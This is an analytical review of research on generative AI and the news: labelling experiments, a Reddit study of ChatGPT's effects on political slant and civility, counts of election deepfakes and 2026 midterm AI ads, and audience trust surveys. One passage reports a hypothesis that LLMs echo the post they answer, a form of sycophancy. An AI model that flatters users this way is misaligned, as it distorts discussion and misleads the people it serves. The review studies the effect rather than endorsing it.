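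Even the reversed labels made headlines seem more accurate than no labels did. People may take any label as a sign that somebody has checked the story. Participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts gave the highest ratings to headlines it classified as accurate and the lowest to those it classified as inaccurate. That comparison probably exaggerates ChatGPT's influence, because the headlines classified as inaccurate may have looked doubtful anyway. Following ChatGPT's verdicts also helps readers only when the verdicts are right.

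*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with discussion threads on simulated social media. People who saw an AI-generated summary wrote better comments, with no consistent rise in toxicity or negative feeling, but they participated less. Their comments also came to resemble the summary, so if a summary on a real platform left out one side's case, commenters could leave it out too. The better comments are encouraging but do not show that people dislike the other party less.

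### Who loses trust when an assistant is wrong

The EBU worries that readers will blame broadcasters for mistakes that assistants attribute to them. Its report cites a BBC survey in which 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People's predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence of how they would react. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers reported slightly less trust in their newspaper after the quiz on AI images but visited it more.

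An outlet can lose trust in this way only if the reader notices the error and connects it with the outlet. Many readers will not notice, since they use an assistant to avoid reading the original. They may believe the error and trust the outlet and the assistant as much as before. The assistant may also not name the outlet. All of Suzgun's questions came from BBC articles, but three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 per cent of its answers. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so companies that respect its rules will cite it less. The prompts in the EBU's audit asked for a particular broadcaster's reports, so the answers probably name the broadcaster more often than ordinary answers do.

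Advanced Television quotes Luis Jiménez of the EBU, who argues that AI assistants prevent news organisations from maintaining trust by hiding bylines and editorial principles from audiences.

None of the audits or experiments described here measured trust in an outlet after an assistant had misreported its story. Researchers could test this by giving everyone a summary with the same error, naming the outlet in only half of the summaries, and then revealing the mistake. If trust in the outlet fell further among people who had seen its name, they would be partly blaming the outlet. Showing some people the original article as well would reveal whether they blame the assistant instead once they know the outlet got the story right.

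## Observation of platforms and elections

Researchers have also looked for effects of generative AI in ordinary political life by comparing online discussions before and after ChatGPT's release and counting AI-made content in elections. A study of millions of Reddit comments reports that liberals and conservatives moved apart on issues but became more civil. The reported divergence on issues probably comes from how the researchers sorted people into camps. Most counts from the 2024 elections found few AI-made falsehoods. American campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements in 2026, but spending figures don't show how the advertisements affected voters.

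### Measuring slant on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They looked for changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Because political talk may vary with the seasons, they compared September 2022 to February 2023 with the same months a year earlier. They attributed a change after the release to ChatGPT only to the extent that it differed from the change after 30 November 2021.

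To measure slant, the researchers searched 2021 speeches by members of Congress for words and phrases that one party used more than the other. For example, Democrats more often said "gun violence" and "voting rights act", while Republicans more often said "gas prices" and "illegal immigrants". The researchers weighted each phrase by how strongly it leaned towards one party, then used the weights to score each comment from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), with 0 as neutral.

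The researchers then sorted authors by the average score of their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021. Authors with an average below 0 counted as liberal-leaning and those above 0 as conservative-leaning.

A phrase often shows what a comment is about but not which side it takes. For example, a liberal who complains about voter ID laws uses a phrase that counts as Republican. Wang and colleagues checked their scores against seven machine-learning classifiers and found a positive correlation with each, but even the strongest explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation in the scores.

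### Did the camps move apart?

Relative to the previous year, comments by liberal-leaning authors became 0.0030 points more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and comments by conservative-leaning authors became 0.0026 points more conservative. Both changes are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe them as large enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. But so many comments score at or near 0 that a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

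The estimates in the paper also show how much each camp moved in each year.

| | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference, attributed to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither camp moved much in the winter after ChatGPT's release. The reported effect comes from both camps' shift towards the middle a year earlier, before ChatGPT was available.

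The way authors were sorted probably explains that earlier movement. Someone who happened to use several liberal phrases in autumn 2021 went into the liberal group. On average, such people use fewer of those phrases later, even if their politics stay the same, an effect called regression to the mean. In the comparison year, the autumn months fall inside the sorting period and the winter months after it, so both groups appear to become more moderate. In 2022–23, both seasons fall outside the sorting period, and no such drift appears. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the 2022–23 change then makes it look as though ChatGPT polarised people.

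Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence, but still attribute it to ChatGPT. They could test the alternative explanation by sorting authors using only comments from June to August 2021, which fall outside both periods they compare.

Wang and colleagues ran three falsification tests, repeating the analysis with a false release date, which should produce no effect. Moving the date back by a year or by six months produced changes about as large as the main result but in the opposite direction, with the camps moving closer together. They take this as evidence that the camps were not already drifting apart before ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but the tests also show that the method can produce an effect of this size without ChatGPT. Regression to the mean would produce both the main result and the reversed ones, given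 where the sorting period falls in each test.

The third false date was 8 November 2022, the day of the US midterm elections, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. In those three weeks, both camps shifted very slightly in the liberal direction relative to the year before, so the election probably did not cause an immediate split. The test cannot rule out slower effects, such as people discussing different subjects after the campaign.

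### Guessing which comments used AI

Wang and colleagues could not see who used an LLM, so they estimated LLM use from the text of comments. They measured each comment's length, its use of the passive voice and how predictable its wording was, since LLMs tend to write longer and more predictable text. They also ran OpenAI's 2019 detector, which estimates the probability that a human wrote a text, and labelled the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest probabilities "LLM-assisted".

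The detector seems poorly suited to Reddit comments. It gave comments an average 29 per cent probability of being human, although most of them predate ChatGPT. One comment that its writer said was mostly written by ChatGPT scored 13 per cent, close to the median of 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that errors average out across millions of comments. That is true of random errors, but not of errors that arise because the detector consistently mistakes a certain human style for AI.

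The reported movement was about four times larger among less active authors than among the most active tenth. Wang and colleagues think less active authors relied more on ChatGPT, because their comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the previous year. But here too the change comes from the comparison year. Less active authors' comments stayed about the same length after ChatGPT's release, but had become about three words shorter a year earlier. Regression to the mean is also strongest among people with few comments, because a couple of stray phrases can determine which group they are placed in.

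Wang and colleagues propose that LLMs polarise discussion by echoing the post they are asked to answer, a form of sycophancy. In their study, LLM-assisted replies moved further from the writer's usual slant towards that of the post or comment they answered. This made replies to the writer's own side more extreme and, to a lesser extent, replies to the other side more moderate.

The vocabulary of a discussion could produce the same pattern. Under a post about gun violence, people on both sides will write "gun violence" and score as more liberal. The comments labelled LLM-assisted are also longer, which gives them more room for such phrases. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people an LLM to write their replies and then asking readers which side each reply supports.

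### A more civil tone

The finding on civility is more robust because it does not depend on the comparison year. Wang and colleagues scored hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", a method that agreed with experts' judgements 74 per cent of the time. Hostility fell by about 0.004 points (about 0.03 standard deviations) in both camps after ChatGPT's release and hardly changed a year earlier.

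Toxicity, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002 points. The drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, although it was clearer when the researchers averaged each author's comments by day.

Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human, and it fell most among very active authors, who showed little sign of using an LLM. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and that other people adapted. The end of the election campaign is at least as plausible a cause. The midterm campaign peaked in autumn 2022, while autumn 2021 had no comparable national contest, so hostility could be expected to fall more in the second winter. The falsification tests cover slant but not hostility.

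A civil tone is also only a stand-in for affective polarisation, because people can express contempt politely or swear at a politician on their own side. Conservative-leaning authors' hostility fell by 0.0058 points in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. If dislike of opponents had fallen, replies to liberals should have changed more. Wang and colleagues caution that they measured what people wrote, not what they believed or felt.

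### Counting AI-made content in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes to disrupt them. Simon and Altay (2025) collected the available counts in *Don't Panic (Yet)*.

| Place | Material examined | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1 per cent |
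| United Kingdom | Viral falsehoods in the general election | 16 confirmed cases |
| European Union and France | Viral falsehoods in both elections | 11 cases combined |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9 per cent |
| United States | Election misinformation recorded by the News Literacy Project | About 6 per cent |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Less than 1 per cent |

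These counts come from different organisations with different methods, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, they share some limitations. Fact-checkers choose what to check and may fail to recognise a good fake, and a count of items does not measure how many people saw each one.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

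The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, reported more negative findings. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) draws on 215 incidents of generative AI use and covers all 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. IPIE found at least one incident in 80 per cent of these countries, and generative AI had a harmful role in 69 per cent of incidents. Parties and candidates were responsible for a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors for a fifth, while nearly half had no known source.

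The two results are compatible. IPIE built its database from media reports, and its press release describes the incidents as having been "portrayed" in a harmful role. Journalists are more likely to report a malicious fake than a translated speech. Harm is also broader than deception, since an obvious fake can still humiliate someone. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) combined two tracking projects and identified seven practices rather than making a simple split. These practices include informing, dissenting, defaming and impersonating.

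### The case that fears were overstated

Simon and Altay argue that AI influenced the 2024 elections far less than many people had predicted, partly because mass persuasion rarely works well. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, neither polarisation nor support for the candidates changed measurably.

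AI makes false articles cheaper to write but does not give readers more time, and voters already see more election material than they can absorb. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and a fake article from an unknown account has to compete with those sources for their attention.

Simon and Altay add that the supply of falsehoods was never the main constraint. People who want stories against a politician can already find plenty, and an old photograph with a false caption is often enough. The Bangladeshi and American counts support this, since cruder fakes were much more common than deepfakes in both.

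They also doubt that realistic fakes will make people distrust everything. They expect people to become more selective and rely more on sources they consider authoritative, which would fit the rise in visits to the Süddeutsche Zeitung after its quiz on AI images. They argue that alarm about AI may itself make voters less willing to trust elections.

Their case is strongest on votes, which most of the cited experiments measured, and weaker on polarisation. If people mostly look for falsehoods that suit their existing views, as Simon and Altay and the *WIRED* analysis argue, a fake will rarely win anyone over. But it could still make a politician's opponents dislike that politician's supporters more. The experiment that removed advertisements measured polarisation, but it tested ordinary campaign advertising in 2020, not deepfakes.

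Simon and Altay say the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones. They reason that if AI had swayed many voters, it would have left traces in polls or turnout. A slow loss of trust in the news might leave no such trace on election day.

### Replies from those who see slower harm

Daniel Schiff, who worked on the liar's dividend experiments, makes the objection most relevant to polarisation. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, he says that deepfakes in 2024 seemed to "stir partisan animus" quite effectively and helped entrench misleading views of candidates. This is his observation, and the article quotes no measurement of voters' feelings. In the same article, the security specialist Bruce Schneier says AI did not drive two of the campaign's biggest false stories, about migrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

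The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, compared the risk to "a cancer" rather than "a heart attack". It expects AI to add paranoia and uncertainty to societies that already distrust their governments, their media and each other. If that is right, counting viral fakes in a single campaign is the wrong test. Supporters would need to show that trust falls faster where people see more AI-made content, and that AI is the cause.

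In *Brave New Ballot*, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems also argues that the early findings from 2024 do not justify reduced vigilance, pointing to the volume and pervasiveness of synthetic content. This is a reasonable argument about preparation, but it does not show that voters were more affected than Simon and Altay believe.

Counts of viral falsehoods can also leave out harm to particular people. International IDEA's *Artificial intelligence and information integrity* describes how people used AI to abuse female and LGBTQIA+ candidates in Brazil and Mexico in 2024. Such abuse could discourage people from standing for office even if few voters see it. Simon and Altay agree that AI-assisted harassment is serious and worry that the focus on whether AI sways elections distracts from it.

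Finally, Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) notes that much of what campaigns do with AI happens internally and largely in secret. A candidate's speech drafted with an LLM, for example, will not appear in any database of deepfakes. Many such uses are harmless or helpful, so the hidden uses are not necessarily the worst ones.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 weaken one part of the sceptics' case, that campaigns made little use of AI to persuade voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found far more AI-made advertisements than in 2024. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gave an early total at the start of October. Later that month the project's count reached 220 advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle,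 according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its figure was "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the post-election total and says that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Better detection may explain part of the growth since 2024, but it could hardly explain a rise of more than 3,000 times. The $187 million is still little more than 1 per cent of the $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for the entire 2024 election cycle.

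Many of these advertisements appealed to dislike of the other party. AI let Republican groups show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Xinhua describes one advertisement that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another attacked a Republican candidate for governor by showing him embracing Clinton.

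Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they were made by AI or contained AI material. Viewers therefore often saw these videos without the labels that researchers have tested in experiments.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), published after the vote, reported that Republicans had suffered heavy losses despite paying for most of these ads, and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats.

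The results make a large effect on votes unlikely, but a small effect would be hard to detect from them. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. Campaigns may also spend most against the opponents they fear most, and those opponents would tend to do well even if AI advertisements lost them votes. Election results also don't show whether Republicans who saw the videos came to dislike Democrats more, or whether Democrats resented being targeted.

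### What observation and experiments can each show

Only observation can establish how much AI-made content people meet outside a study and who pays for that content. An experiment can measure how volunteers react to a deepfake, but it cannot show how many deepfakes went viral in Britain in 2024. Observation can also cover years and whole communities. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments encourage other people to be polite, but researchers who give a chatbot to one person at a time would miss any such effect.

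Researchers usually cannot tell from observational data why something changed. The midterms and ChatGPT's release came three weeks apart, and researchers cannot fully separate their effects even with 6.9 million comments. Random assignment solves this problem because an election affects both groups in an experiment equally. Experimenters can also ask people how they feel about the other party, whereas Wang and colleagues had to infer feelings from people's words.

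A field experiment during a campaign would combine some of these advantages. Researchers could randomly assign areas to receive either an AI-made attack advertisement or a conventional one with the same message, then survey voters in both groups of areas about the parties and the news media. The surveys would have to reach people who had not agreed in advance to watch the advertisements, since most voters pay little attention to political advertising.

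## Surveys of news audiences

Recent surveys show that far more people use generative AI than a year earlier, but few want it to make their news. Trust in news fell in 2026 after holding steady for three years, but the surveys can't show whether AI contributed.

### Use of AI for information and news

The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country in August and September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, and the researchers treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as meaningless.

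*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of respondents across countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025. The two surveys did not cover the same countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers only six, which do not include Australia, Finland or Norway.

The 38 per cent is probably the average for the original six countries, although Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, describes it as the average for all nine. The researchers limit comparisons over time to countries they surveyed in all three years. If so, the comparison covers the same countries each year.

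| Used generative AI in the past week (six countries) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The first and last rows certainly cover the same six countries, and both figures grew by half between 2025 and 2026. The figure in the middle row grew only slightly faster, so adding three countries could not explain much of its growth.

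### What people notice and what they expect

Many people also come across AI without looking for it. In the 2026 survey, 57 per cent said they had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in the past week, mostly in search engines. On average, 24 per cent had seen content labelled as made by AI, and 20 per cent had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

These figures include only what people noticed and remembered, so they leave out AI-written articles that people took for a journalist's work. People may also overlook labels. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of those who saw a labelled AI image did not say that AI had made it.

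Exposure also differs between countries and age groups. In 2025, 70 per cent of people in Argentina and 64 per cent in Britain had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, compared with 29 per cent in France. That year, 59 per cent of 18-to-24-year-olds and 20 per cent of people aged 55 and over used generative AI weekly.

Attitudes to AI in journalism have changed much less than its use. In 2026, 12 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 per cent with AI-made news under some human oversight, and 67 per cent with news made by people. Comfort also depends on the task. In the 2025 survey, 55 per cent were comfortable with journalists using AI to edit grammar but 19 per cent with artificial presenters, according to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*.

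The researchers also asked people how they expected AI to change the news. They report net scores, the percentage who expect more of a quality minus the percentage who expect less. In 2025 the scores were +39 for cheapness, +22 for being up to date, −8 for transparency and −19 for trustworthiness. In 2026 people still expected AI to make news cheaper but less transparent and less trustworthy. A score of −19 is possible even if most people don't expect trustworthiness to fall, for example if 40 per cent expect a fall, 21 per cent expect a rise and 39 per cent expect neither.

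Some of this pessimism may reflect distrust of journalists more than worry about AI. People were optimistic about scientists and healthcare workers using AI but pessimistic about governments, politicians, social media companies and news media using it, mainly because they thought these groups were dishonest. Someone who already distrusts the press has reason to expect it to use AI badly, so a survey that finds distrust of the news and worry about AI in the same people can't establish which came first.

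### Trust in news before and after ChatGPT

The Digital News Report, a separate and larger annual survey, measures trust in news by asking people whether they can trust most news most of the time. For the 2026 edition, researchers surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts average trust in news at 37 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The figure was 40 per cent in each of the previous three years.

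In earlier editions, trust was 38 per cent in 2020, 44 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and 42 per cent in 2022. Both the rise and the start of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Trust then stayed at 40 per cent while millions of people started using such chatbots. The set of countries surveyed has changed, so differences of a point or so between editions mean little.

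Trust in news fell significantly in 29 of the 48 places in 2026. The sharpest declines were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The institute attributes the fall mainly to causes outside journalism, such as political instability, declining trust in institutions generally and politicians' attacks on reporters. It also points to the growing share of news that people get through social media, which they trust less.

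In the five countries where overall trust in news fell most, the ratings of individual news brands all changed much less. In experiments, however, AI labels have lowered trust in the outlet that uses them but not in the press as a whole. If newsrooms' open use of AI had caused the 2026 fall, the ratings of individual outlets would probably have fallen more than they did.

### Why the trend cannot isolate AI

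To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how much people would have trusted the news in 2026 without AI, which a trend in survey results doesn't show. Trust may have stayed at 40 per cent from 2023 to 2025 because AI made no difference, or because AI lowered it by 3 points while something else raised it by 3. Trust might also have fallen in 2026 without chatbots.

Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind about any source. Suppose people rate their trust in news from traditional outlets at 50 out of 100 and in news on social media at 22, and their overall rating is an average weighted by how much they use each. If traditional outlets supply 64 per cent of their news, overall trust is 40. If that share drops to 54 per cent, overall trust drops to 37.

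The actual change in habits was smaller. The share of people using social media and video networks for news grew by 3 percentage points in the year to 2026, which probably explains only part of the fall in trust. AI could contribute in the same way. Only 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, so overall trust could fall as more people get news from them, even if the chatbots made no mistakes.

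Comparing countries is one way to look for an effect. The table combines the institute's findings on chatbots with changes in trust reported by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

| Country | Use of chatbots for news, 2025 to 2026 | Change in trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No increase | −5 points |
| United Kingdom | No increase | −5 points |
| Germany | No increase | +1 point |
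| Spain | Doubled | +2 points |

Trust fell in two countries where chatbot use for news did not grow, and held steady or rose slightly in the one where it doubled. This is evidence against growing chatbot use being the main cause of the fall, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI, since the comparison covers only four countries and the small rises could be sampling error. People in Britain who never use a chatbot still see AI answers in search results and may worry about deepfakes. Concern about false news online rose by at least 4 points in every western European country surveyed.

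### The party divide behind the American average

In the United States, Republicans distrust journalists far more than Democrats do. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,057 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026 for Northwestern University's Medill journalism school and the non-profit Alliance for Trust in Media, using a panel recruited from randomly selected households. According to the Local News Initiative's *Alliance for Trust/Medill Trust Tracker* (2026), 77 per cent of Republicans and 24 per cent of Democrats said that most journalists try to manipulate the news for political or commercial purposes, while 11 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats said that most try to report as accurately as possible. Because the question is about motives, it measures cynicism more than scepticism, in Quiring and colleagues' terms.

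The divide is so wide that distrust of the press is part of the polarisation researchers are trying to explain. People who dislike Democrats may distrust newspapers they see as pro-Democrat. Distrust may also come first, leading people to partisan sources that make them dislike Democrats more. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make it hard to study trust and polarisation as independent outcomes.

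The split also makes a change in average trust ambiguous. The table applies invented changes to the percentages of people who said that most journalists try to be accurate. For simplicity, it assumes that the parties are equal in size and nobody is independent.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 61 | 11 | 36 | 50 |
| Both fall by 5 | 56 | 6 | 31 | 50 |
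| Democrats fall by 10 | 51 | 11 | 31 | 40 |
| Republicans fall by 10 | 61 | 1 | 31 | 60 |
| Democrats fall by 10, Republicans rise by 10 | 51 | 21 | 36 | 30 |

In three of these cases the average falls by 5 points, but the gap between the parties stays the same, narrows or widens. In the last case the average doesn't change, although opinion in both parties does. A researcher who saw only the average could not tell whether the country had become more divided over the press.

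Republicans' trust is also already so low on this measure that a further large fall in the average would have to come mostly from Democrats. Such a fall would be bad for newspapers, but it would narrow the gap between the parties and so count as less polarisation.

Changes in trust within one party affect the national figure. Columbia Journalism Review's *The trust trap* reports that American trust in the media rose slightly in 2026, to 33 per cent, in a survey by the polling company Gallup, mostly because Republicans had become more trusting. The Digital News Report for the same year shows American trust falling by 5 points to 25 per cent, and to 15 per cent on the political right. Gallup asks a different question, whether the media report fully, accurately and fairly. Someone looking for AI's effect could find support for a rise or a fall in trust, depending on which survey they chose.

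### Stated attitudes and recorded behaviour

People use AI more than their opinions of it would suggest. In the NORC poll, just over two-thirds of Americans had little or no trust in news from chatbots. People who use chatbots for news trust them more. In the nine-country survey, 72 per cent of those who used AI for news trusted its answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a lower figure from the Digital News Report, 44 per cent of users, compared with 20 per cent of the public as a whole. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or they may come to trust them through use.

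People use AI more for convenience than because they trust it. When Simon and his colleagues asked people why they used AI, 64 per cent chose faster and easier answers, while 21 per cent said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Stephanie Edgerly, who helped lead the NORC survey, likewise says of news in general that "low trust does not necessarily mean low use."

Readers' behaviour in experiments can also differ from what they say. A picture labelled as AI-generated did not measurably reduce sign-ups to The Conversation's newsletter, and subscribers to the Süddeutsche Zeitung visited its website more after a quiz that slightly lowered their trust.

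The survey answers still have some value despite these results. The newsletter experiment involved one AI picture, and the German newspaper's readers were returning to work by journalists. Neither experiment offered people a newspaper written entirely by AI, which only 12 per cent say they would be comfortable with. Readers might well cancel their subscriptions to such a newspaper.

People's accounts of their own habits need similar caution. In the Digital News Report, 42 per cent of those who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder reports that only 4 per cent regularly click through. This is probably a share of everyone surveyed, since 42 per cent of the 10 per cent who use chatbots for news is about 4 per cent. Both figures depend on what people remember or like to think they do, and the institute warns that their actual behaviour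 may differ.

Traffic records can show changes that such survey questions miss. The share of people who call search their main way to news has not changed among older people and has fallen by 3 points among those under 35. Yet the institute cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier. These findings can both be true if people search as often as before but read the answer at the top of the page without clicking through to a website.

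## Measurement problems and missing evidence

Some of the disagreement about AI's effects comes from how researchers measured them. Only about a third of the articles reviewed in *The role of (social) media in political polarization* defined polarisation. Most researchers who studied affective polarisation compared people's ratings of allies and opponents, but one team asked people whether candidates for governor were strong leaders, and another used people's choice between candidates. Research on media trust has similar problems, and studies of AI have others, such as software that misclassifies human writing as machine-generated.

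### Moving to the middle without closing the gap

A chatbot can move everyone closer to the midpoint of a scale without bringing the parties closer together. Suppose it argues against each user's opinion of a carbon tax and moves everyone 10 points towards the midpoint of 50. If each party is split evenly between supporters and opponents of the tax, the gap between the party averages does not change.

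| | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat strongly in favour | 90 | 80 |
| Democrat slightly against | 40 | 50 |
| Republican slightly in favour | 60 | 50 |
| Republican strongly against | 10 | 20 |
| **Average distance from midpoint** | 25 | 15 |
| **Gap between party averages** | 30 | 30 |

Polarisation has fallen by two-fifths on one measure and not at all on the other, the gap between the party averages. That gap is unchanged because each party has members on both sides of the midpoint, so their movements cancel out in the party average. It can also stay the same when both parties lean the same way. If all Democrats start at 90 and all Republicans at 70, and everyone moves 10 points towards the middle, the parties are still 20 points apart.

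Hruschka and Appel's finding that counterarguments from a chatbot moved people towards the middle therefore doesn't show that the parties came closer together. Walter's first trial is more informative because he published separate averages for liberals and conservatives. Those averages converged. Researchers can calculate both movement towards the middle and the gap between parties from the same answers, so reporting both would take almost no extra work.

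### What feeling thermometers capture

A feeling thermometer records whether people like or dislike a party but not how intense their feelings are. Two voters may both rate a party at 20, even though one is furious and the other hardly interested. *Beyond Valence* (Kasper, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) examined this intensity in surveys of about 1,000 people each in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. It found that intensity was distinct from liking and helped to explain political engagement, extreme views and attitudes to democracy, often better than the usual measures did.

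Experiments that use only feeling thermometers could miss an effect of AI. AI-made attack videos might make people angrier about a party they already rated at 10 out of 100 but barely change their ratings. Piccardi and colleagues are an exception, since they asked X users about anger and sadness as well as warmth.

Answers also depend on whom people have in mind. The Polarization Research Lab describes a study in which people were much less hostile to supporters of the other party when asked about moderates with little interest in politics. When given no such details, people were nearly as hostile as when asked about extreme partisans who often talk about politics. Yet most supporters of both parties are fairly moderate and not very interested in politics.

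This makes the chatbot experiments harder to interpret. Someone who has just talked to a civil chatbot playing a Republican may picture a milder Republican when she next rates Republicans on a feeling thermometer. Her rating would then rise even if she felt the same about the Republicans she sees shouting on television. Replacing a false stereotype is still useful, but it may not make her more tolerant of committed opponents. Researchers could test this by asking separately about mild and committed Republicans.

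*Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of such choices, warns that even seemingly harmless ones can substantially change results. The factors it lists include the target of the question, whether people answer to an interviewer or alone, and which party holds power. A change between two surveys may therefore have nothing to do with AI if one took place by telephone and the other online, or if a different party took power in between.

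In countries with many parties, researchers must also decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80, its ally at 70, the main rival at 30 and a small extremist party at 0. The first three parties each have 30 per cent of the vote, and the extremists have 10 per cent.

| Her own party's rating minus | Score |
|---|---|
| The rating of the party she likes least | 80 |
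| The rating of the main rival | 50 |
| The average of the other three | 47 |
| The average of the other three, weighted by votes | 37 |

All four scores describe the same feelings. A fake video could not change her scores by lowering her rating of the extremists' leader and party, because that rating is already 0. If the video lowered her rating of the ally, only the last two scores would rise. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* favours weighting by party size, since large parties matter more in politics.

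The feeling thermometer seems to work outside the United States. In *Validating the feeling thermometer as a measure of partisan affect*, Gidron, Sheffer and Mor tested it with a panel in Israel, where several parties compete, and their results supported its use. Another team compared several measures among students in nine European countries and found that they worked well across cultures, though students may differ from other voters.

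### Toxicity as a stand-in for hostility

Researchers who can't question a platform's users often use software to score the toxicity of their posts instead. The software learns from human judgements. In the training data for the model that Wang and colleagues used on Reddit, a comment's score is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. A high score indicates offensive language, which is not the same as dislike of the other party.

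In "F*** You Biden", Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) scored 2.4 million replies to political posts on X during the 2024 US election campaign and used an LLM to infer each user's party.

| Median toxicity, from 0 to 1 | Replies from the same party | Replies from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| To Democratic posts | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| To Republican posts | 0.164 | 0.263 |

Replies from opponents were more toxic than replies from allies, as one would expect if toxicity reflects dislike of the other side, but the two groups overlapped a lot. The effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen reply from an opponent would be more toxic than one from an ally about 58 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if party made no difference. Much of the toxicity in a political discussion is therefore rudeness that also occurs between allies.

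Average toxicity also depends on who replies to whom. Suppose replies from allies score 0.16 and replies from opponents score 0.24. If opponents write a quarter of the replies, the average is 0.18, and if they write three-quarters, it is 0.22. The average rises even though neither group has become more hostile. Republicans did in fact write 66 per cent of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote 29 per cent of the replies to Republican posts. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving separate figures for replies to each side.

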